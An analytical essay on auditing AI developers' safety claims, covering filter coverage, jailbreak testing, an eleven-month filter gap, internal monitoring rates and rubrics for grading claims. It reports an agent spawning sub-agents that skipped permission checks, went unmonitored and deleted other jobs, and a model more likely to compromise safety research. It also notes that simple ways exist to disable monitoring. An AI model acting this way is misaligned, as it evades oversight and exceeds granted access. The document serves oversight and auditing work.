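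Testers can learn how much a model's safety depends on its safeguards by running the same tasks with them on and off. Suppose two models each give usable help with 4 of 100 dangerous tasks when their safeguards are on. With safeguards off, one helps with 80 tasks and the other with 5. The safeguards block 95% of the dangerous help from the more capable model and only 20% from the weaker one. But if both sets of safeguards fail, the more capable model will help an attacker with 16 times as many of these tasks.

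Outsiders often can't run this comparison. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or configurations unavailable through public interfaces. Simula notes that similar practices are common across the industry. These results may describe the model accurately, but customers may not get the same performance.

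### What a claim of sufficient safeguards needs

A developer that finds a dangerous ability will usually argue that its safeguards are good enough. To support that argument, it has to show:

- which route to the harm each safeguard blocks;
- what share of its products, users and traffic the safeguard covers;
- how the safeguard held up against attackers who adapted to it, and how much effort they made;
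- how quickly the developer finds and fixes failures;
- how much risk remains.

A safeguard can work perfectly and still be irrelevant to the route an attacker takes. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the conversation filter, and a customer with a jailbreak can misuse it however well the weights are protected.

Coverage can matter more than the quality of the safeguard. If a filter covers a share *c* of the traffic and misses a share *m* of the attacks it sees, the share of all attacks that get through is

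> c × m + (1 − c)

A filter that covers 95% of traffic and misses 1% of the attacks in it lets through about 6% of all attacks. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% lowers this only to 5.1%, whereas extending the filter to 99% of traffic lowers it to 2%. These figures hold only if attacks are spread evenly across the traffic, because attackers who can find the unfiltered part can get all their attacks through.

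### How safeguards hold up under attack

Anthropic protects its public models in layers. Its safeguards plan for ASL-3, the level of protection it uses against weapons risks, includes filters that block harmful conversations as they happen and more powerful filters that look for jailbreaks afterward. If the blocking filter misses 10% of attacks and the later check misses 20% of those, 2% get past both, provided nothing disables both layers at once.

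In the same plan, Anthropic describes "universal" jailbreaks as the most concerning kind. These get detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field despite the safeguards. Outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in Fable 5's bug bounty, which pays people who find jailbreaks, and none produced a universal one.

This is useful evidence, but the number of attempts matters less than who makes them. Mowshowitz concluded from the August risk report that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A few specialists working for a week could therefore be a harder test than thousands of casual attempts. Developers should report the attackers' skill, their hours, what they knew about the safeguards, and whether they could change tactics after each failure. Anthropic wants its internal testers to outperform its bug bounty participants, but that goal is too modest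 if UK AISI already does better than both.

Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks is also open to question. Anthropic thinks sustained help over many conversations raises the risk more than a single exchange does. Mowshowitz agrees that it probably does, but points out that an attacker may be stuck on one or a few problems, so one good answer could make a big difference. The focus seems right for novices, who would need help with almost everything, but it is less reassuring about experts, who may need help with only one problem and are the main concern with novel weapons.

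Real misuse provides another check on these tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in all but one case, which involved copying the abilities of a Fable or Mythos model. The stronger filters on Fable 5 may have kept attackers away, but there may also have been fewer cases because fewer people used these models. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, and Mowshowitz mentions that relatively few people have adopted Fable 5. The cases also include only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

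### Eleven months without filters

The contractor chats mentioned earlier are the clearest example of why coverage matters. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people rate and test its models.

According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access to the models and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even attackers who wanted to make already known weapons. It thinks such an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors, for instance in red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it).

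The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. Blocking and logging were supposed to back each other up, but this setting turned off both, so nothing the filters would have flagged was blocked or reached a reviewer.

Press accounts of the disclosure do not explain how Anthropic found the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 concerned a different failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models they were not assigned to work with. They could reach one of these models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks with no blocking biological filters in place.

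Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had written during the gap for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though they found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

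The conclusion is plausible, since few people want to build such weapons and fewer still would look for a contractor job to do it. But if an attacker did get a red-teaming job, their transcripts would be among the 378, and staff apparently read only 30 of those. Finding nothing in 30 random transcripts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 34 concerning ones in the full set.

The length of the conversations is also weak reassurance. The figures work out to an average of about 2,660 exchanges per person, so someone could have spread a project over many short conversations. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic gives this risk as one reason for keeping customer data for 30 days, since weapons development may be visible only across many requests that each look harmless alone. An auditor would want to know whether the review linked each person's conversations, and how many planted examples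 Sonnet 5 caught.

In February, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low". It has since raised its rating for that period to "low", saying that the report did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. The rating changed because Anthropic had been wrong about where its filters were running, not because the models had become more capable or anyone had found a new jailbreak.

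No test of the filters would have revealed this, because such tests measure how often a filter stops the attacks that reach it. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether other traffic bypasses the filter. Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had gotten around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had literally gone around them.

Statements about safeguards can hide the same problem. While the gap was still open, Anthropic wrote in its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had "activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025". That was true of the models, but many readers would have assumed that the safeguards also applied to everyone using them, apart from exceptions Anthropic had deliberately approved.

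An auditor should ask for a list of every route to the model, including apps, APIs, contractors, evaluators and staff, and the share of traffic on each route that passes through the filters. A developer can easily check this by regularly sending a harmless test message through each route and confirming that the filter blocks and records it.

The response time also needs a clear starting point. Anthropic contained the stolen-key incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors' access had been open for several weeks. The filter gap lasted eleven months, and readers learned of it about four months after it ended. Developers should report how long a failure went undiscovered, how long the fix took, and how long they waited to disclose it.

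Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap and correcting its rating. The company says the discovery makes it more likely that "other, similar issues unknown to us" exist. That seems right, and it is a reason to be cautious about current ratings as well as old ones.

### Approved users with fewer safeguards

Developers deliberately give some users fewer safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 plan lets certain users get model output that the filters don't restrict. Security researchers may need this access because a filter that blocks an attacker's questions can also block a defender's.

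For these users, the developer needs evidence about its screening, its logs and the partner's own security, and results from the public product can't replace that evidence. Anthropic has asked organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow practices such as isolating the tests from the internet by default, checking that isolation before every evaluation, and monitoring runs as they happen. At the end of August 2026, it was still developing similar practices for partners using Mythos 5.

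These practices are sensible, but they rely on the partners to follow them. An auditor should ask how many organizations have agreed to them and whether anyone checks that they comply. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had largely depended on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defense, and later acknowledged that it had needed several layers.

### Use inside the company

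Employees often use models before release, and some models are never released. Filters on public products are irrelevant to Model 2, for example, because Anthropic has no plans to release it. The main safeguards against a misbehaving internal model are limits on what it can access and monitoring of what it does.

Anthropic uses two AI monitors, one that reads only a model's output and another that also reads the prompts. ai.rud.is lists the coverage given in the August risk report:

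| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
| --- | --- |
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A monitor that reads a random 25% of requests has a 94% chance of seeing at least one of ten bad ones. If it reads only 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of 100 bad ones. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

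The monitor also has to detect problems in the material it processes. In Anthropic's tests, a second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Staff review only about 50 cases a week, so without the second stage they would face far more alarms than they could handle.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. This reassured Mowshowitz until he realized that the known weaknesses were worse. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring but withholds the details from the public report, partly to keep them out of training data.

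In one incident outside this coverage, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and nothing monitored any of them. Anthropic noticed only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

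Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier models as agents, so the table may already understate the coverage. An auditor should use the figures that applied on the date of the claim.

### Downloadable and stolen models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its safeguards, because filters on its servers don't come with the download and users can train the model to stop refusing. Beam's relatively high refusal rate on dangerous biological requests therefore applies to the model as Reflection AI released it, and a determined attacker could lower that rate.

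For such a model, the relevant results are those from tests with safeguards off, preferably after fine-tuning. The developer can still argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability or adds little to existing risk. The developer might also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo than refusal training. But that is a claim about what the model is able to do, so the developer should test whether the model has the dangerous ability.

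Anyone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, as they could a downloadable model. Anthropic's ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or governments with previously unknown attack methods, and Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets a standard that would. A claim that filters make a model safe therefore holds only as long as no such insider or government steals the weights.

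### Safeguards that do not exist yet

Developers often describe planned and existing safeguards in the same paragraph. In its August 31 post, Anthropic wrote that it had built and deployed a filter that stops models from probing or escaping a test environment. It also wrote that it was "building controls" to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An auditor should count only the filter as a safeguard in place, because the controls were still being built.

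In the August risk report, Anthropic similarly lists protections for automated research that it intends to complete by the time its models reach the threshold, including logs of all critical AI development and much stronger security. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to completing all of them. On the risk that a model hides backdoors in code, Anthropic writes that it believes "such mitigation should be possible" and that it would invest the resources if required. This may be true, but a possible future mitigation can't lower the risk from a model already in use.

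Existing safeguards can be incomplete. On the report's coverage date, Anthropic's defenses against copying a model by training another on its output applied only to Fable 5, and the company called them "not yet highly robust".

An auditor should count only safeguards that were running on the date of the claim, and only for the products they covered. If the claim depends on a plan, the auditor should state in the verdict what the risk is until the developer completes the plan.

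### The risk that remains

A developer should estimate the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. Anthropic rates its current risk from chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible. It also gives some numbers for novel weapons, but these describe the danger in general rather than that remaining risk.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. The overall estimates Anthropic cites range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups.

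Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, especially the chance of accidental release. Even without AI, he would put the risk above 0.2% a year, which is roughly the top of the range. Publishing the numbers is still much better than only calling the risk "low".

To estimate residual risk from this, Anthropic would also need to estimate how much its models raise each factor with safeguards in place. Suppose its models without safeguards would double the chance that an attempt succeeds. At the top of the range, that would raise the risk from 2% to 4% per decade. If the safeguards prevented 90% of the increase, the models would still add 0.2 percentage points. If the safeguards were that effective only for users behind the filters, and half of the dangerous users were not behind them, the models would add 1.1 percentage points.

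## Scoring a claim and what the score means

After these checks, an auditor has findings about one claim and may want to turn them into a grade. Several published instruments do this, but they grade different things.

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, grades how a developer reports its chemical and biological tests. Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues, record the context of an evaluation, such as who ran it and what access they had. Samadi grades a single claim. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated the policies of 12 companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades the companies themselves.

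| Instrument | What it grades | Scale | What a high grade leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STREAM | The reporting of each chemical or biological test | 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to 28 criteria | Whether the test was any good |
| Audit Cards | The context given in an evaluation report | 0 to 2 on nine components | Whether the evaluators did good work |
| Samadi's framework | The public support for one claim | 0 to 4 in eight categories, weighted to give a total out of 100 | Whether the model is safe |
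| Stelling and colleagues' ratings | The commitments in a safety framework | 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria | Whether the company keeps them |
| Future of Life Institute's index | A company's safety practices | Grades in six domains and overall | Whether any particular claim has support |

The choice of rating method can change how companies compare. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas other raters also consider things like safety research and model cards.

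The raters' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They took their criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the low scores partly reflect how young AI risk management is. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices their peers already use. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. The raters disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

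A company's overall grade doesn't show whether a particular claim has support. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, but it gave no probability with its "very low" rating for Opus 5.

### How STREAM works

A grader using STREAM scores each test in a report separately. A criterion earns half a point if the report includes everything listed as the minimum, and a full point if it also includes all or most of what is listed for full credit. Extra detail can't make up for a missing minimum item. The 28 criteria fall under six headings, and the table gives one example from each.

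| Heading (number of criteria) | Example of the minimum | What full credit adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance (3) | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | The score ranges that would show this, the reason for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Whether human graders mostly agreed | A statistic for their agreement |
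| Model elicitation (3) | Which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they did not |
| Model performance (3) | A measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval | The number of test runs |
| Baseline performance (5) | How much time and which resources the human participants had | How the researchers motivated them and how long a typical question took |
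| Results interpretation (5) | Which results could have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |

Six of STREAM's nine criteria on construction and grading apply only to tests that aren't multiple choice, and its five criteria on interpretation can be applied once to the whole report. STREAM covers only benchmarks, so it is not enough to grade an uplift trial or a red-teaming exercise.

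Graders count only what is in the developer's report. If a benchmark's paper gives expert scores but the report omits them, the developer gets no credit for them. That omission can affect how readers understand the result.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found a good example when they applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

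What a score shows also depends on which version of a test the developer runs. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between the models. OpenAI could not have flagged its use of the easier version as a departure from the recommended method, because the creators published their recommendation after the o3 report.

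Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were met fully. Individual tests met fewer. The best-reported test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, described elicitation in full, or specified what results would have overturned its conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed of their time, and reporting has improved since. But even OpenAI's card for Astra would probably fall short on specifying what results would overturn its conclusion, because it has no rule for combining its thresholds.

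### Findings without a total

Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its summary reports findings instead of a score.

Some of the findings favor Anthropic. It disclosed more than the other two companies about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination and had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling the user.

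CAISS was most critical of how the card presented declines in safety. In UK AISI tests reported in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling self-harm risks and at blocking prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads. CAISS says Anthropic reported these results quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines.

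The charge is only partly fair. Anthropic writes in the card's summary that the models generally perform similarly to earlier ones on user wellbeing and other policy areas, but acknowledges "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It adds that changes to the instructions for claude.ai largely fixed these problems. Those changes would not automatically protect people who use the models through another company's product, so a careful reader would want to know how the models perform there.

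A disclosure score would have missed most of this, because Anthropic did disclose the results. The problem CAISS identified is how the headline relates to the results, which an auditor has to describe in words.

### Samadi's score for one claim

Samadi's framework comes closest to what an auditor of a single claim needs. The auditor rates the document from 0 to 4 in each of eight categories. A 0 means the element is absent or purely rhetorical, a 2 means it is partly specified with important gaps, and a 4 means it is explicit, backed by evidence, and open to challenge and revision. Each category then contributes

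> weight × rating / 4

points to a total out of 100.

Samadi demonstrates this with a passage from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI promises to publish information about its test results for major releases, and about safeguards for models beyond the High threshold, with redactions where necessary.

| Category | Weight | Rating | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object and scope | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
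| Threat model and path to harm | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Capability evidence and elicitation | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Threshold and decision rule | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Safeguards and residual risk | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Governance and challenge | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Transparency, redaction and uncertainty | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Monitoring, incidents and revision | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **61** |

The passage loses a point on scope, for example, because OpenAI partly decides for itself which releases are "major". It gets only 2 for safeguards because it doesn't describe how the public could judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

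Samadi reports confidence in the evidence separately, as High, Medium or Low, and gives this passage "Medium". That means readers can inspect the methods, but key evidence remains internal or only partly tested by outsiders. The separation is useful because a well-organized document can rest on evidence nobody outside the company has seen. The label is debatable, though, because Samadi defines confidence as Low when a claim depends mainly on redacted, unspecified or future evidence, and this passage is a promise about future disclosures.

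The framework is one author's proposal, and Samadi offers no evidence that different people would reach similar scores with it. Samadi calls the weights "intentionally approximate", and in this example they barely affect the score, since equal weights would give 62.5.

Samadi's written verdict is more informative than the score of 61. According to the verdict, the passage shows that OpenAI has a disclosure policy, but not that anyone has independently verified a particular model's safeguards.

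A claim can also score high and be wrong. In June 2026, Samadi described Anthropic's February risk report as "highly audit-ready" because of its clear structure. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed the contractor filter gap that the report had missed and raised its rating. The clear structure made the report's argument easy to follow, but nobody could have found the error by grading that structure.

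### Averages, weakest links and gates

In a weighted average, strength in one category makes up for weakness in another. With Samadi's weights, a document rated 0 for its threshold and 4 in every other category would score 88. One rated 0 for capability evidence and 4 in every other category would score 86. Both scores are well above OpenAI's 61, even though the first document has no result that could have changed the decision and the second has no evidence about what the model can do.

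A safety argument is usually more like a chain in which every step must hold, so small doubts add up, as they did for the inability argument. If five independent steps are each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. Averaging the steps' probabilities can also hide a weak step. If four steps are 99% likely to hold and the fifth is only 50% likely, the average is about 89%, but the chance that all five hold is about 48%.

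Multiplying Samadi's ratings in the same way would be a mistake because they aren't probabilities. A rating of 3 out of 4 for governance doesn't mean the governance has a 75% chance of working.

One alternative is to score a document by its weakest category. This prevents good prose about governance from hiding a missing threshold, but it discards most of the information. Under this rule, 18 of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues graded would get 0, mostly because they omitted how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. The reports' actual averages ranged from 0.22 to 1.44, so some very different reports would get the same score.

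Another alternative is a pass-or-fail gate, which McCaslin and colleagues use in addition to points. They consider a report informative enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every STREAM criterion. They give half points only to recognize good-faith efforts. None of the three reports from spring 2025 would pass, so the gate also provides little information about which is better.

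Gates work better when there are only a few and each concerns something the claim can't do without. For most safety claims, three would be enough:

1. The claim identifies a system and a harm.
2. At least some of the evidence concerns that system, with the relevant safeguards on or off.
3. Some possible result would have changed the developer's decision.

A claim that fails any of these is unsupported as written, however good the rest of the document is. If a claim passes them all, the auditor can grade it on the remaining categories. Alternatively, the auditor can grade each flaw by severity, as METR does.

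A claim's score should depend on its weakest element when the conclusion needs every element, but on its strongest when any one of them would be enough. Stelling and colleagues, for example, let a company earn full marks for robust evaluation either by doing it internally or by getting it from third parties, and they take the higher score.

### Stating confidence and recording doubts

Safety engineers in other industries have worked on this problem for longer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries one of those engineers' approaches, Assurance 2.0, on a small part of the safety case template for cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which have to hold.

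They calculated overall confidence in two ways. The product method multiplies the confidence in each component. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. To get 95% confidence in the conclusion, both methods need about 99.3% in each component:

> product: 0.993^7 ≈ 95.2%
>
> sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 95.1%

The product method assumes that the components are independent. Summing the doubts works without that assumption and gives the lowest overall confidence that the individual doubts allow, so it is safer when one mistake could undermine several components.

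Barrett and colleagues suspect that such high confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially in judgments about the future. A complete safety case would be harder still, because with 70 components, each would need about 99.93% confidence.

A developer can strengthen a safety claim by giving several arguments for it. If two arguments are independent and each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But arguments aren't independent if they share an assumption, which can easily happen, as it does with Anthropic's four arguments against pervasive misalignment.

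A developer can also make a weaker claim. It may be impossible to be 95% confident that a model poses no cyber risk, but possible to be 95% confident that the chance of an attack causing $1 billion in damage is below 1% a year. An auditor should record both the size of the risk (below 1% a year) and the developer's confidence in that estimate (95%), because a low risk stated with little confidence may be more worrying than a moderate risk stated with high confidence. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to trust in a weather forecast, which depends on the forecaster's track record.

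To estimate the individual probabilities, Barrett and colleagues propose a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning, and revise. Their version uses language models in place of the experts. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but it doesn't make the estimates correct. Models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds.

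The researchers conclude that trying to produce the numbers can improve a safety case even if the numbers are hard to defend, because it forces people to look for doubts. Safety engineers call a doubt that could undermine an argument a "defeater". Barrett and colleagues suggest deciding which defeaters to investigate first based on how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

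For example, suppose an auditor has two doubts about a claim that a model can't break into hospital networks. The first is that the testers may have used too small a token budget. This is fairly likely, would invalidate the argument, and would take a few days to check. The second is that the expert baseline may be slightly too low. This is just as likely, but it would barely affect the conclusion and would take months to fix. The developer should start with the token budget, but couldn't have worked that out from a percentage alone.

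Barrett and colleagues also want people outside the company to search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. An auditor can do part of this search using public documents. The most useful result of an audit is often a list of unresolved doubts and what would settle each one.

### When graders disagree

Even a detailed rubric leaves room for judgment. Stelling and colleagues had to decide whether a framework "partially" addressed a criterion, worth 25%, or "moderately" addressed it, worth 50%. They acknowledge that reasonable people might choose differently, so they had other researchers review every score and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 judgments so that readers can dispute specific ones.

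McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two model reports with a nearly final version of STREAM, then clarified the standard's wording. Reed and two colleagues later applied the finished version. Two of them graded most tests independently, then all three discussed the disagreements, settled a few by majority vote, and invited the companies to object. The process was careful, but all three had helped write STREAM, and people who hadn't helped write it might agree less often.

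Small disagreements between graders can add up to a big difference in the total. Suppose a second grader applies Samadi's framework to OpenAI's passage and, in each category, is equally likely to choose a rating one lower, the same, or one higher. The second total would fall between about 54 and 68 roughly two-thirds of the time. If the second grader were one point stricter in every category, the total would be 36.

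Two people should grade a claim independently and publish both sets of ratings with their reasons. Readers should ignore small gaps between scores, such as the one percentage point between Meta and Google DeepMind.

### Credit for withheld evidence

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private, but the instruments differ on how much credit they should get for what they withhold.

Samadi allows partial credit if the document explains what is missing and why, and still gives readers enough information to assess the claim. Work the document doesn't mention earns little or no credit, even if the developer may have done it. McCaslin and colleagues give credit for withheld details only if the report includes the independent party's statement mentioned earlier.

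Anthropic's August risk report, for example, left out the simple ways to disable the company's internal monitoring. Under Samadi's rule, Anthropic's explanation for the omission could earn partial credit. Under a rule like STREAM's, someone outside Anthropic would also have to examine the omitted details and report on them.

STREAM's rule is better for important evidence, because a developer can write a good explanation for withholding almost anything. But the value of an outside statement depends on what the reviewers report having done. "We received the elicitation details" is much weaker evidence than "we reviewed them and found no obvious way to raise the score". An auditor should quote the statement, check who paid for the review, and give credit only for what the reviewers assessed.

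### Reports written for the checklist

Once developers know the criteria, they can write reports that satisfy them without running better tests. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, a grader checks whether a report states that someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether it describes how the test was developed.

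This makes empty answers harder to write, but a developer can still get full credit for some unimpressive answers. For example, it can report that it didn't test the model under different conditions and explain why, or say that nobody disagreed about the results and outline how it would have handled a disagreement. Those answers are fine for a standard that grades openness, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of safety. Some criteria also apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has left out something that applied.

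The answers might also be false. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting guidelines don't solve this, and note that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action. Promises are even harder to grade, because a company can raise its score by promising more, and the score won't fall when it breaks the promise. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

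A company could mention all eight categories without offering stronger evidence, so Samadi grades the connections between them. A threat model has to lead to a test, a threshold to a decision, and a safeguard to a reduction in a particular risk. An auditor can check this by picking one threshold in the document and asking which result would cross it and what the developer would then have to do. If the answers aren't in the document, it should get no more than 1 out of 4 for its threshold, however long the discussion.

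## A complete audit of one claim

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and every less capable Anthropic model. METR spent about seven weeks examining the claim. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the risk was very low, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR also saw documents that Anthropic has not published, so its review supplies details that an auditor would normally have to leave blank.

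### What the claim covers

Anthropic gave this risk the lowest rating of the four catastrophic risks in the report. It rated the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. The case for the lowest rating takes up five pages, compared with 45 for sabotage.

In full form, the claim reads roughly as follows:

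> Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model [with which tools?] poses at most a very low [what probability?] risk of a catastrophe through automated research in any field [with what confidence?]. This claim covers any use [presumably] from February 2026 until the next risk report, under ongoing monitoring of the model's research ability and goals.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It explicitly does not adopt a legal definition such as the one in SB 53, so the rating does not measure the likelihood of smaller disasters, such as one that causes a billion dollars in damage.

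By April 27, when METR sent Anthropic its finished review, Anthropic's best model was Claude Mythos Preview. METR pointed out that neither the claim nor its own review applied to that model.

The executive summary also words the claim more strongly than the passage METR examined. In that passage, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to) the point" of fully automating research, and that this was enough to consider the risk "low". In the summary, Anthropic described the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research and the risk as "very low". An auditor should check whether the evidence supports the summary's wording, because that is what most readers see.

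### From the threat model to the test

Anthropic's concern is that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power within or between nations. Models with dangerous goals might also use such abilities to cause a catastrophe themselves. Written out, the argument that Opus 4.6 poses little risk of this kind has four steps:

1. The catastrophe requires a model that can fully automate research in an important field.
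2. Models will be able to automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research.
3. A model that could fully automate AI research could also replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
4. Opus 4.6 could not replace one, even with somewhat better tools.

We can easily accept that a model able to do all of a company's research could do its most junior research job, but the other steps need more support.

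METR objected to the assumption that only full automation is dangerous. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Even a model that did 80% of a researcher's work almost instantly and couldn't do the other 20% could make the researcher up to five times as fast without replacing them.

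METR thought Anthropic was probably right that models would automate AI research before other fields, but wanted an explicit argument. Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in several fields, cited uplift trials, or asked specialists who had tried to automate their own work. Without such evidence, readers can't tell how much warning the proxy gives. If models could automate some dangerous kind of chemistry six months before they could automate AI research, a test of AI research would give no warning. METR did not investigate this deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity.

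Anthropic listed two safeguards against this risk: monitoring for research ability and assessing models for dangerous goals. These could detect the danger but would not reduce it, so the rating depends almost entirely on what Opus 4.6 could not do.

### A survey of 16 employees

Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its software and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

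Eleven of the 16 participants answered "under 50%" at first. Anthropic followed up with the other five by direct message and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report that "none of the participants believed" Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers of "under 50%" and one missing answer.

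METR found seven problems with the survey or with how Anthropic reported it. METR dropped two from the updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

| Problem | METR's rating |
| --- | --- |
| The lowest possible answer was "under 50%" | Significant |
| Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant (original review only) |
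| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| The wording leaned toward ruling the ability out | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the question | Minor (original review only) |

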